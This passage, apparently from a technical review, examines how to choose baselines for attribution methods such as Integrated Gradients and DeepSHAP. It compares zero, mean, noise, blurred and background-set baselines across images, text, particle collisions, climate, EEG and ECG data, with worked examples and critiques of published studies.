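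Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for using an all-zero input as the baseline. When people state a car's speed, they assume a stationary road as the reference, and Cui and Fan think that people who describe a picture similarly assume a black picture. They add that both humans and models understand images through pixel values, which implicitly start at 0.

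Cui and Fan also reject the advice to look for a baseline whose output is near zero. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in an image and returns a box and a class score for each. DETR still returns boxes and scores when given a black image. Finding an input that produces a desired output is almost impossible in a deep network, so Cui and Fan choose the input first and accept whatever output it produces. They believe the near-zero rule seemed to work for classifiers only because the softmax pushes the scores of most classes close to zero anyway.

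The coordinates of a box have no neutral value, which is a good reason not to demand a neutral output from every model. The argument for using zero as the baseline is weaker, because which colour gets the number 0 is a convention. If someone inverted every training image, so that 0 meant white, a network could learn the same task equally well, but the all-zero baseline would be a white image. Many networks also receive normalised inputs, from which the software has subtracted the average. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that zero then stands for the mean state. So an array of zeros can be black, white or an average colour, depending on how the developer prepared the data.

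Cui and Fan's experiments can't settle the matter either, because they test completeness, which is how closely the attributions' total matches the difference between the two outputs. Any baseline passes that test if the calculation uses enough steps. Cui and Fan also concede that a user may choose any baseline, as long as the attributions are read as explaining the difference between two inputs. Zero is then a default for people with no other comparison in mind, and AttributionLab shows that it can fail.

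A third group of researchers chooses the baseline by the model's output. Hentschel describes a method by Izzo, Lipani, Okhrati and Medda (2021) that puts the baseline on the decision boundary, so that the attributions explain why the model decided one way and not the other. The method assumes that each feature pushes the output in a consistent direction. It searches along a single line of candidate inputs until it finds one with a neutral output.

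Hentschel agrees that the baseline's output should be meaningful, but objects to relying on one constructed input, which may not resemble anything in the data. He also defines neutral as the model's average output over the data. For the lender, that would be 8% rather than the 20% cutoff, so his default compares the input with a typical case. He notes that the same procedure also works with a decision threshold.

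In a nonlinear model, the average input usually doesn't produce the average output. Hentschel's example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. Both features average 0, and f(0, 0) = 1, but the average output is 2 because (x₁ − 1)² averages 2. A user who takes the feature means as the baseline will explain how far a prediction is from 1 while believing that they are explaining how far it is from the average prediction.

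An output of 2 doesn't identify a single input, because every point on the curve (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ = 2 produces it. The next table illustrates the consequence for the input (3, 1), whose output is 5, using attributions calculated for this example. IG and Baseline Shapley give the same values here because the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
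|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the feature means | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The last three baselines all produce the average output, but x₂ receives a negative attribution with one, zero with another, and the entire difference between the prediction and the average output with the third. Requiring a neutral output therefore rules out some baselines but doesn't determine which of the rest to use.

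Hentschel therefore uses a background set of real observations whose outputs are close to the average. In a simulation with this function, a single constructed neutral point gave average attributions of 1.68 for x₁ and −1.62 for x₂. A set of 101 real observations gave 0.62 and −0.56, close to the result from neutral inputs simulated from the true distribution.

He also trained a network to read handwritten digits, with 98% accuracy on test images, and measured how far its output for several common baselines was from its average output. On a scale that accounts for the normal spread of outputs, the distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for a random sample of 100 images and 0.16 for his own set of 100 images. His method selects images to make this distance small, so its low score doesn't show that the attributions are more faithful. The results for the black and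 mean images are more informative, because they show that two popular single baselines were far from neutral. With ten digits, a neutral output also has to satisfy nine independent conditions, so a search along one line generally can't find an input that produces it.

If few observations have outputs near the chosen level, a neutral background set has to include some that are further away, and Hentschel recommends reporting the remaining gap. The mixed inputs in Shapley calculations may also be unrealistic, even when every baseline is a real observation.

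The remaining position is that the baseline specifies the user's question, so several baselines can be right. Hentschel cites Merrick and Taly (2020) for the point that the background set determines which "what if" question Shapley attributions answer. On this view, the rows of the lender's table are correct answers to different questions.

This view can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues', because the user is free to choose the question, but whether a given baseline fits that question is a matter of fact. Suppose a user asks why AttributionLab's network gives an orange-patched image a different output from an all-black one. IG with a black baseline would correctly show that the background pixels matter, because changing them from black to dark grey changes the output. The result would be wrong only if the user presented it as a list of the pixels that the network uses to find the most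 common colour.

### When a true baseline can be known

Of the four comparisons, only the one with absence needs a true baseline. A user has good grounds for claiming to know it when three conditions hold:

1. The value that stands for "missing" has a physical or designed meaning, such as the resting value of a sensor.
2. The model saw inputs like the baseline during training.
3. The model's output at the baseline is neutral.

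AttributionLab's dark grey image meets all three, because Zhang and colleagues designed both the images and the network.

The third condition needs adjusting when one of the possible answers is that something is absent. In the brain-scan experiment by Geiger and colleagues, the right output for an unaltered scan is a confident "no object" rather than 50%. For the rare disease in the earlier example, the right output is the disease's base rate. In these cases, the user should check whether the baseline produces the output that a good model would give without evidence.

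Real applications usually don't meet at least one of these conditions. Photographs don't meet the first, because no colour in them always means that nothing is there. Black, for example, can be night, fur or a tyre.

Medical records show how the other two can fail. Suppose a hospital's software enters a special code for any blood test that a patient hasn't had. The code has a clear meaning and appears often in the training data. But the baseline would be a record in which every test is missing, and most patients lack only a few, so the training data may contain no such record. If the data do include some, they may belong mostly to patients who looked too healthy to need tests. The model could then learn to associate an empty record with low risk, and its output for the baseline would be below the base rate.

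To check the conditions, the user can run the model once on the baseline to get its output and search the training data for similar inputs. Deciding what a value means requires someone who knows how the data were produced. If a condition fails, the user can instead compare the input with a typical case or a specific alternative, neither of which requires an input that the model treats as empty.

### Particle collisions

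Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider search for rare collisions that produce new particles among far more numerous ordinary collisions. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to tell the two apart, using about a million simulated collisions. The rare collisions produced a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and the ordinary ones came from ten known processes. The network's inputs were physical quantities such as momenta, masses and the angular distances between particles.

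A record of zeros can't represent absence in such data. Some quantities can never be zero, and for others zero is an informative value. An angle that runs from −π to π, for example, is zero in one particular direction. A collision record in which every value is zero also doesn't describe anything physical.

Bardhan and colleagues instead compared the rare collisions with ordinary ones, to find which features the network uses to tell them apart. If they had used a single ordinary collision as the baseline and it happened to have a high total momentum, that feature would have received little credit. They therefore averaged IG over 200 ordinary collisions, 20 from each of ten processes. One version counted the processes equally, and another weighted them by how often they occur. For each baseline, they averaged the attributions over 5,000 of the rare collisions.

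Total momentum across the beam ranked first with every baseline, as the physicists expected, since heavy quarks release a lot of energy. They also expected high attributions for two related features, the momentum of the lepton (an electron or a similar particle) and the missing energy, but neither ranked near the top with the zero baseline. The zero baseline and the equally weighted average both put the masses of some particle jets in the top five, although these masses hardly differ between rare and ordinary collisions. Only the average weighted by frequency ranked the jet masses much lower.

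Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the top-ranked features from each list. With up to about 15 features, the lists from both averaged baselines led to better accuracy and better sensitivity to the rare collisions than the list from the zero baseline. The frequency-weighted average did slightly better than the other average. Performance levelled off at around 12 features.

The experiment is good evidence that the averaged baselines pick out more useful features, but weaker evidence about which features the original network used. A feature can help a new network even if the old one ignored it, and the old network may have relied on jet masses. Bardhan and colleagues also ran an ablation test, which is closer to that question, but found no clear pattern. They blame the large number of features, many of which may carry overlapping information.

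### Skin lesions

A black baseline can also contain the evidence it is supposed to lack. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a standard image classifier to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from two kinds of benign lesion. They mention that black is a common baseline for retinal images in diabetic eye disease, but rejected it for skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma. IG would give a very dark lesion almost no attribution, since it barely differs from the baseline.

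Margeloiu and colleagues argued this from the formula and did not report any attribution maps with a black baseline. The size of the effect would depend on how dark the lesion is, since brown is still some distance from black. Completeness could cause a second problem. Suppose the network gives an all-black image a 70% probability of melanoma and a patient's lesion 90%. The attributions would then add up to only 20 percentage points, and the other 70 would not be attributed to any pixel. Running the network once on a black image would show whether this happens.

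They used random noise instead, either as the whole baseline or added to the original photograph. Their main finding was that networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs gave sharper maps that concentrated on the lesion, with either noise baseline. But they judged the maps by eye and were comparing networks, so the result doesn't show that noise is a good baseline. Pure noise also fails the second condition for a true baseline, because the networks learned from photographs of skin.

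If a dermatologist wants to know why the network classified a lesion as melanoma rather than a harmless mole, photographs of harmless moles are a more natural comparison than an image with no lesion.

### Climate and weather

Many geoscience models predict a quantity, such as a temperature, so they have no decision threshold from which to define a neutral output. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) used IG and DeepSHAP, with three baselines, to explain the output of a network that estimated the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures.

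With a baseline of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C. They covered much of the tropics and subtropics, where the sun heats the planet most. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted the land and the midlatitude oceans. With the map for 2025, they explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025. These attributions were small and did not highlight El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

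IG and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results when they shared a baseline, so in this experiment the baseline mattered far more than the method. Higgs and colleagues consider all three baselines physically defensible. The zero baseline is still the least secure of them, because a planet at 0°C everywhere is unlike any year that would be used to train such a network. The unseen-data effect can therefore distort the attributions even when the question being asked is clear.

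An average can be unfamiliar too, as Higgs and colleagues' own experiment illustrates. They used Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The state (x, y, z) circles endlessly within a butterfly-shaped region called the attractor, switching between its two wings at irregular times. Higgs and colleagues trained a network that forecasts the state a short time ahead almost perfectly. The all-zero state is an equilibrium off the attractor, so attributions measured from it explain departures from a state the system never visits. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state as the baseline for IG and Shapley values. The most important variable overall was y under both methods.

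Higgs and colleagues caution that a mean state may never occur, and this follows from the equations for Lorenz-63. The two wings are mirror images, so x and y both average zero over a long run. If x and y were ever both exactly zero, the first two equations would keep them there, and the third would make z shrink towards zero. The system would then approach the equilibrium and never return to the wings. A system that keeps circling can therefore come near its mean state but can't pass through it.

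They did not measure how much this harms the attributions, but they did compare each method's attributions with a reference that replaced the network's gradients with gradients from the equations. With one exception, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built in the same way. For methods that start from a chosen baseline, that reference also follows a path from a baseline. The high correlation therefore suggests that the network had learned realistic gradients along the path, but it can't show that the mean was the right baseline.

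For forecasting models, Higgs and colleagues suggest three other baselines: the average conditions for the date, a reference forecast, or another member of the same ensemble (a group of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). The average is a typical case, but it may again be a state that never occurs. A reference forecast or an ensemble member is a specific alternative, and is at least meant to be a state the atmosphere could reach.

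## Choosing a single baseline input

After deciding what to compare the input with, the user has to supply that baseline as numbers. This is simple for a specific alternative, such as a photograph of a harmless mole, because the image already consists of pixel values. "No signal" has no such ready-made values. For a photograph, it could be represented by a black image, a grey one, a blurred copy or random noise, and each choice makes a different assumption about what missing information looks like. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several of these on a network trained on photographs and doesn't identify a best one. Each candidate has a characteristic error that a user can anticipate.

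### Why features that match the baseline get zero

IG multiplies by each feature's difference from its baseline value, so a feature that matches its baseline gets zero attribution, however much the model uses it. DeepSHAP with a single baseline and exact Baseline Shapley also give such a feature zero attribution.

With a black baseline, IG can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that IG gives no credit to the parts of an object that match the baseline, whichever constant colour the user picks. Colours close to the baseline get reduced credit because their distance from it is small.

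According to the same article, the developers of IG acknowledged this property, and it follows from the definition of a baseline. If the baseline value means that a feature is missing, a feature with that value should get no credit. This reasoning holds when the value does mean absence, as black does in AttributionLab's pixel-counting task, but it fails when the value is itself evidence. Alibi's *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for an open-source explanation library, gives the example of a model that decides whether a photograph shows day or night. The model probably relies on dark pixels, but a black baseline gives them no credit.

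Suppose the "night" score is 1 minus the average brightness, where black is 0 and white is 1. A photograph that is 90% black sky and 10% white street lamps then has a score of 0.9.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Total attribution, black pixels | Total attribution, white pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| White | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0 |

With the black baseline, only the lamps get attributions, and these are negative, even though the photograph scores 0.9 for "night" because it is dark. Running the model once on the baseline would reveal the problem here, since an all-black image gets the highest possible "night" score and so can't represent an absence of evidence.

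The killer whale is a harder case because the network may recognise it by its pattern of black and white. An all-black baseline probably scores close to zero for "killer whale", so it passes that check. But the black flank gets zero attribution because its pixels are the same in both images, even if the network uses them. A second run with a white baseline could give those pixels some attribution.

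### Candidates for images

A **black** baseline sets every intensity to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues used it for everyday photographs and retinal scans. They argue that it contains no objects, that it is a valid input and that people also see it as an absence of signal. Random noise contains no objects either, but they note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges make a map easier to read but not more accurate. Black is easiest to defend when the camera records black where nothing is present, as in fluorescence microscopy. It typically undervalues dark features, and this error is worst where darkness is evidence, as with melanoma.

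A **white** baseline sets every intensity to its maximum. This is a natural choice for scanned text or line drawings, where white is blank paper. In photographs, white can be snow, cloud or a wedding dress, and IG would assign these pixels zero attribution. A white baseline also reverses the bias of a black one. Dark pixels are now farthest from the baseline, so they tend to get larger attributions for the same gradient.

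The **dataset mean** is the average of the training images, taken either at each position or over all positions in each colour channel. Using it assumes that a missing pixel has its average value. The mean lies near the middle of the data, so no pixel can differ from it by the full range of the scale. However, Sarpong and Commey point out that it can be highly atypical, since the mean of a large photograph collection is a uniform grey image. Grey objects, such as elephants and roads, then receive little or no attribution because they match the baseline. If the images are aligned portraits, the position-by-position average looks like a faint face, so it contains some of the features that the baseline is supposed to lack.

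A **blurred copy** of the image can serve as the baseline, with each pixel replaced by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The idea comes from Fong and Vedaldi, who deleted parts of an image by blurring them. It is intuitive because a blurred photograph seems to have lost information. But blurring removes fine detail, so edges and textures get most of the attribution. Pixels in the middle of a plain wall or a clear sky barely change when blurred, so they get almost none.

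The user also has to choose the width of the blur. If the blur is narrow, the object remains recognisable and the network gives the baseline nearly the same score as the original, so there is little difference in score to attribute. As the blur widens, the baseline approaches the photograph's average colour and behaves more like a constant-colour baseline. Recording the baseline's score at several widths shows the width at which the network stops recognising the object.

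You can make a **random noise** baseline by drawing each pixel's intensity uniformly from the valid range, or by adding Gaussian noise to the original photograph and clipping values outside the range. A wider Gaussian makes the result closer to uniform noise, but a narrow one leaves the object visible.

A noise baseline doesn't suppress attribution for any particular colour, but a single draw will match the input in places by chance. In a 224 by 224 colour image, about 8% of the 150,528 values, or about 12,300, will fall within 10 levels of the original if the original intensities are not near either end of the scale. These values are scattered as speckle, and all three channels will be this close in only about 28 pixels. Another draw would move the speckle, so the map depends on the random seed. Averaging over several draws reduces this effect. Pure noise also looks nothing like the photographs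 a network learns from, and averaging doesn't fix that.

The **most distant valid image** sets each intensity to 0 or 255, whichever is further from its value in the photograph. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value by at least half the scale, which removes the blind spot completely. But *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* argues that this image doesn't represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original. An intensity of 127 becomes 255 and an intensity of 128 becomes 0, so two greys that look identical become white and black. The result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, often with the object's outline still visible, and attributions from this baseline explain the difference between two pictures of the same thing.

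Unlike these recipes, the maximum-entropy baseline depends on the model's output. It is an input, found by search, for which the classifier's predicted class probabilities are as close to equal as possible.

### When an array of zeros is not black

A user who chooses black may still end up with a different baseline, because software usually rescales images before the network receives them. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual procedure divides each intensity by 255, subtracts the colour channel's average (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by its standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225).

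After this step, an array of zeros is a grey image of about RGB (124, 116, 104), the dataset mean listed above. Black is about (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80), and white is about (2.25, 2.43, 2.64). The next table shows how the mistake changes the distance from the baseline in the red channel.

| Red intensity of the pixel | Distance from black | Distance from an array of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.12 |
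| 60 | 1.03 | −1.09 |
| 124 | 2.12 | 0.01 |
| 255 | 4.37 | 2.25 |

If the gradient is the same along both paths, as it is in a linear model, the pixel at 60 gets attributions of opposite sign from the two baselines. The pixels that always get zero attribution are also now mid-grey instead of black. The attributions are correct for a grey baseline, but anyone who thinks the baseline was black will misread them. Users can avoid this mistake by creating a black image in ordinary RGB values and preprocessing it the same way as the photograph.

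This error is easy to make because many implementations use an array of zeros as the default baseline, as Sarpong and Commey note. According to its documentation, Alibi sets every baseline value to 0 if the user supplies no baseline. Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch networks, did the same for IG in its releases up to 2025. The SHAP library's explainer for DeepSHAP instead required the user to supply background data in that period. Defaults can change between versions, so it is safer to pass a baseline explicitly and record it.

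### Shifting the input without changing the prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, isolated the effect of coding with two networks that differ only in how they receive the data. The first reads handwritten digits with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second receives the same digits with 1 subtracted from every intensity, so that they run from −1 to 0. To compensate, the researchers adjusted the constant terms in the second network's first layer. With m for the shift, w for a unit's weights and b for its constant term,

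$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^{\top}(x+m)+b_2 = w^{\top}x+b_1$$

The two networks therefore have the same unit values, outputs and gradients. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. Kindermans and colleagues argue that their attributions should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

IG met the requirement when the baseline was black, defined as the lowest value in each dataset, but not when it was an array of zeros. Under IG's formula, a pixel that equals the baseline gets no credit. In the first network, zero is black, so IG can credit the white strokes of the digit. In the second, zero is white, so only the background can receive credit.

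Another shift made IG fail with the black baseline too. The researchers added a fixed checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it. The checkerboard had no effect on the predictions, but it appeared in the attributions with both IG baselines. In a last test, they used a hand-drawn cat faint enough to leave the digit visible, and the cat appeared in IG's explanation for the digit.

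This looks like a serious flaw in IG, but the method can pass all of these tests if the baseline gets the same shift as the input:

$$(x_i+m_i)-(x'_i+m_i)=x_i-x'_i$$

The distances and the gradients along the path are then unchanged, so the attributions don't change either. In the checkerboard test, the equivalent of a black image is a black image plus the checkerboard. Kindermans and colleagues instead used a uniform image at the lowest value in the shifted data, which isn't equivalent to black for the second network. Their experiment is good evidence that a baseline's meaning depends on how the data are coded, but weaker evidence against IG itself.

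Their practical warning still holds, because the remedy requires knowing about the shift. A person will notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that audio and text allow no such visual check, so a badly coded baseline could go unnoticed.

### Text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. IG runs on these numbers, and the user usually adds up the results for each token. A baseline therefore needs an embedding for every position in the text. The usual candidates are:

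- zeros
- the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length
- the mask token, which stands for a hidden word when a model learns to fill in gaps
- the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended in 2017 using zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They admitted that a zero embedding isn't a valid input, since no word has one, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. For their translation network, they kept the start and end markers of the sentence in the baseline and set the embeddings of all other tokens to zero.

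Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared all four candidates in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their model was BERTAgent, a version of the language model RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They explained its scores for about 4,700 texts, including tweets, film reviews and personal stories. Like the translation researchers, they used the blind spot deliberately, leaving special tokens unchanged in the baseline so that these would get zero attribution.

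The choice of baseline made little difference when the researchers removed the highest-ranked words and measured how much the score changed. The mask token was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal. Zeros kept the baseline's own score closest to zero at most text lengths. The mask token's one advantage was the smallest numerical error for a given number of steps. The researchers chose zeros with 300 steps.

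The mask token may have done worst because RoBERTa wasn't trained on texts made entirely of masks. Its original training used the mask token throughout but hid only a minority of the tokens in each text, and the later training that turned it into a scorer probably contained no masks. The result comes from one model, and removal tests have their own problems, so it doesn't rule out using the mask token elsewhere.

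The case for the mask token is stronger for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several rounds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the IG baseline for such a model. Training masks tokens at every position, so the paper argues that the model has learned to treat the mask as "no information at this position". In training, a token is normally either masked or not, so the model has seen the two ends of the path from mask to word but not the blends in between. This contradicts the paper's claim that the path runs through states the model was trained on.

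Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token and have no mask token. According to the same paper, zeros and padding tokens are out of distribution for these models, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), IG with an all-zero baseline gave disproportionate influence to the first tokens of a passage and obscured the word "Columbia", which decided the model's answer. The gradients were very large near the baseline, so the out-of-distribution part of the path dominated the total.

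A likely reason is that these models rescale each token's numbers to a standard size inside every layer. When the numbers are close to zero, the rescaling magnifies them, so a tiny change in the input becomes a large change in the output. Similarly, *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that replacing tokens with zeros during training often made gradients explode, while replacing them with the average embedding did not.

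*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that IG performs poorly on large language models. This may be partly because the paper scores each token by the norm of its attribution vector instead of the sum of its attributions, so large positive and negative errors can't cancel. *GrAInS* (2025), which gives a masked or zero embedding as an example of a baseline, finds IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). These findings are compatible, because IG could be the most reliable of the three methods and still assign too much attribution to the first tokens.

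*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, uses the embedding of a single space as its baseline. A space is a real token with little meaning of its own, but a long run of spaces is unusual text, and in code, spaces can change what a program does.

Another option is to use other tokens from the same text as the baseline, but this brings back the blind spot. *LIG* (2026) traces how tokens influence one another within a transformer layer. When a token's own values are the baseline, its influence on itself is zero by construction. *LIG* replaces that zero with the value from an all-zero baseline, scaled to match the other tokens. For example, if the other tokens' attributions total 0.6 with the first baseline and 1.2 with the all-zero baseline, a self-attribution of 0.4 from the all-zero baseline is halved to 0.2. This gives the token some credit, but its score now combines results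 from two different baselines.

For an autoregressive model, a specific alternative text is often easier to defend as a baseline than an input meant to represent missing information. To find out why a model rated a review as positive, a user could replace "superb" with "average" and keep the rest of the sentence. Both texts are ordinary language, although the path between them still passes through blends of their embeddings that don't correspond to ordinary language. The unchanged words get zero attribution, so this comparison can't show how much they mattered.

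### Brain and heart recordings

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression Detection*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network on electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings from 140 people, half of whom had major depression. Each input was two seconds of electrical activity recorded from 19 electrodes on the scalp. For IG, they planned to compare an all-zero baseline with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training data.

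Because they standardised the data, zero is each electrode's average rather than the complete absence of signal they describe. The difference matters less than it would in photographs, since their filter had already removed any constant voltage and the average should be close to zero volts. Even so, a flat line is unlike a recording from a living brain.

The noise keeps the signal's typical size but destroys its rhythms. It may also add high frequencies that were nearly absent from the network's training data. If the noise samples are independent, at 200 per second, the noise's power is spread evenly over frequencies up to 100 hertz. The filter removed frequencies above 40 hertz, so about 60% of that power would lie above the cutoff.

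Šarčević and Frid report that the ranking of electrodes stayed reasonably stable when they changed the baseline. Their methods describe a Gaussian noise baseline, but their results compare zero with "subject-specific local baselines", so it is unclear which alternative to zero they tested. They also took absolute values of the attributions, which hides all changes of sign, and averaged them over time and then over people, which hides many differences between baselines. The stability therefore applies to which electrodes matter overall and may not extend to moments within a recording.

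DeepSHAP ranked the electrodes quite differently from IG in the same study. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with those of the other methods, where 1 means identical rankings, while IG and another gradient-based method had a tau of 0.93 with each other. Šarčević and Frid attribute the difference to the assumptions behind Shapley values, but DeepSHAP also used a different baseline, a background set of 40 training segments. The baseline is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because a method that shuffled each electrode's data between segments agreed closely with IG.

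Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, reject the zero baseline for electrocardiograms (ECGs) because no state of the body produces a signal of zeros. Their network recognised seven activities, from sitting to running, in recordings from 54 people. Because cardiologists compare an ECG with a normal or resting one, the researchers used a recording made while sitting as the baseline. Scaling the data to lie between 0 and 1 created a further problem with the zero baseline, because it would then be a flat line at the lowest voltage.

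A resting heartbeat is a realistic baseline, but it has to line up with the heartbeat being explained. Take a target of (0, 0, 5, 0) and a baseline of (5, 0, 0, 0), two identical spikes at different times. The distances are (−5, 0, 5, 0), so IG can credit two time points for a difference that is only a matter of when the recording started. Getnet and colleagues therefore slide the baseline along by up to one heartbeat and keep the position where it best matches the target. With t for the target, b for the resting signal and P for the number of samples in a heartbeat, they choose the shift

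$$s=\arg\max_{p\in\{0,\ldots,P-1\}}\left|\sum_{k} t_k\,b_{(k+p)\bmod P}\right|$$

In the small example, this moves one spike onto the other and all the distances become zero.

Shifting the baseline in time can change where its spikes start, but not its heart rate. If the resting heart beats 60 times a minute and the running heart 150 times, the baseline has a spike every second and the target has one every 0.4 seconds. Most of the target's spikes will then not line up with a baseline spike, whatever the shift.

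The alignment may also affect the main finding. Getnet and colleagues report that the QRS complex, the tall central spike of each heartbeat, consistently received low attributions, while the smaller P and T waves before and after it received high ones. They consider this plausible because exercise changes the spike least. But the spike can dominate the sum in the formula, so the chosen shift tends to line up the spikes in the input and the baseline. Where the spikes match, the distance between them is small, so IG gives them low attributions whether or not the network uses them. The researchers illustrate the problem of misalignment but don't compare their attributions with those from a zero baseline, so we can't separate the two explanations.

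### Candidates by type of data

| Data | Candidate | When it is defensible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Black | The camera records black when nothing is there | No credit for dark features; black may be evidence |
| Images | White | Blank paper, as in scans and drawings | No credit for white features |
| Images | Dataset mean | The question is about departures from the average | No credit for grey features; the mean may resemble no real image |
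| Images | Blurred copy | The question is about fine detail | Little credit for smooth areas; narrow blur leaves the object visible |
| Images | Random noise | No single colour can stand for absence | Unfamiliar input; the map changes with each draw |
| Images | Most distant valid image | Avoiding the blind spot matters more than representing absence | The baseline still contains the object's outline |
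| Text | Zero embedding | Tests on the same kind of model support it, as for BERTAgent | Large gradients near zero in autoregressive models |
| Text | Padding token | The model has learned to treat padding as empty | Many models have never learned this |
| Text | Mask token | Training often masked large parts of the text | A text made only of masks may be unfamiliar |
| Text | Space token | Spaces carry little meaning in the task | Long runs of spaces are unusual |
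| EEG | Flat line at zero | The question is about overall electrode rankings | No living brain produces it |
| EEG | Gaussian noise | The noise has the same frequency range as the data | Frequencies that the filter removed from the data |
| ECG | Aligned resting recording | The question is how a state differs from rest | Different heart rates; low credit where the beats match |

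## Choosing a set of baseline inputs

With any single baseline, features whose values are close to the baseline's receive too little attribution. Averaging attributions over a background set reduces this problem, because a pixel that matches one baseline will differ from most of the others. The user then has to decide which population the baselines should come from and how many to use, instead of finding one input that represents absence. Averaging can also hide information, since large attributions of opposite sign can cancel.

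### Expected gradients and its sampling procedure

The most direct way to use IG with a background set is to run it once for each baseline. With 100 baselines and 100 steps along each path, that takes 10,000 gradients for every input explained. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, merged the average over baselines and the average along the path into one, and called the result expected gradients:

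$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here D is the distribution that supplies the baselines, and U(0,1) means that every α between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In practice, the calculation goes like this:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from the background set.
2. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1.
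3. Compute the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it, feature by feature, by x_i − x′_i.
4. Repeat with a new baseline and a new α, and average the results.

A thousand draws require a thousand gradient evaluations and can use a thousand different baselines, but the estimate is noisier because each draw uses only one point on its path. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and baseline 0, a draw gives 2 if α is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, although the correct attribution is 1. After 100 draws, the average will typically be off by about 0.1, even though there is only one baseline. Completeness therefore holds only approximately, and the size of the gap is a rough check on whether there were enough draws.

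Erion and colleagues needed a method that used little compute because they calculated attributions during training, to penalise networks whose attributions had unwanted properties. One draw per example at each training step was enough, since the errors averaged out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction requires many draws because there are no later steps to average out the errors.

Erion and colleagues also compared expected gradients with IG on 18 automated tests, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, but by only 0.1% to 7%. They report a very small p-value, but they calculated it as if the 18 tests were independent. The tests were close variants of each other, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The tests also replaced features with average, resampled or imputed values, which may favour a method whose baselines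 come from the data.

DeepSHAP's background set plays the same role as D. Unlike expected gradients, DeepSHAP doesn't sample points on a path, so it gives the same attributions every time if the set stays the same.

### One black image against 1,000 photographs

Chen and colleagues tested how a background set affects the attributions of dark pixels. Their network classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with 75.56% accuracy. They ran DeepSHAP on three photographs of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich), first with one black image as the baseline and then with 1,000 random training images. They sorted the pixels into ten groups by brightness and added up the absolute attributions in each group.

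DeepSHAP gave the darkest pixels little attribution with the black baseline, even though the photographs contained many of them, but a large amount with the 1,000 training images as baselines. Chen and colleagues found the same difference with IG and with IME, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling.

As the previous section explained, the formulas give black pixels no attribution when the baseline is black. The experiment shows that a background set gives them some, but not that the amount is correct. Chen and colleagues showed plots without numbers, and they judged the dark pixels important by looking at the photographs.

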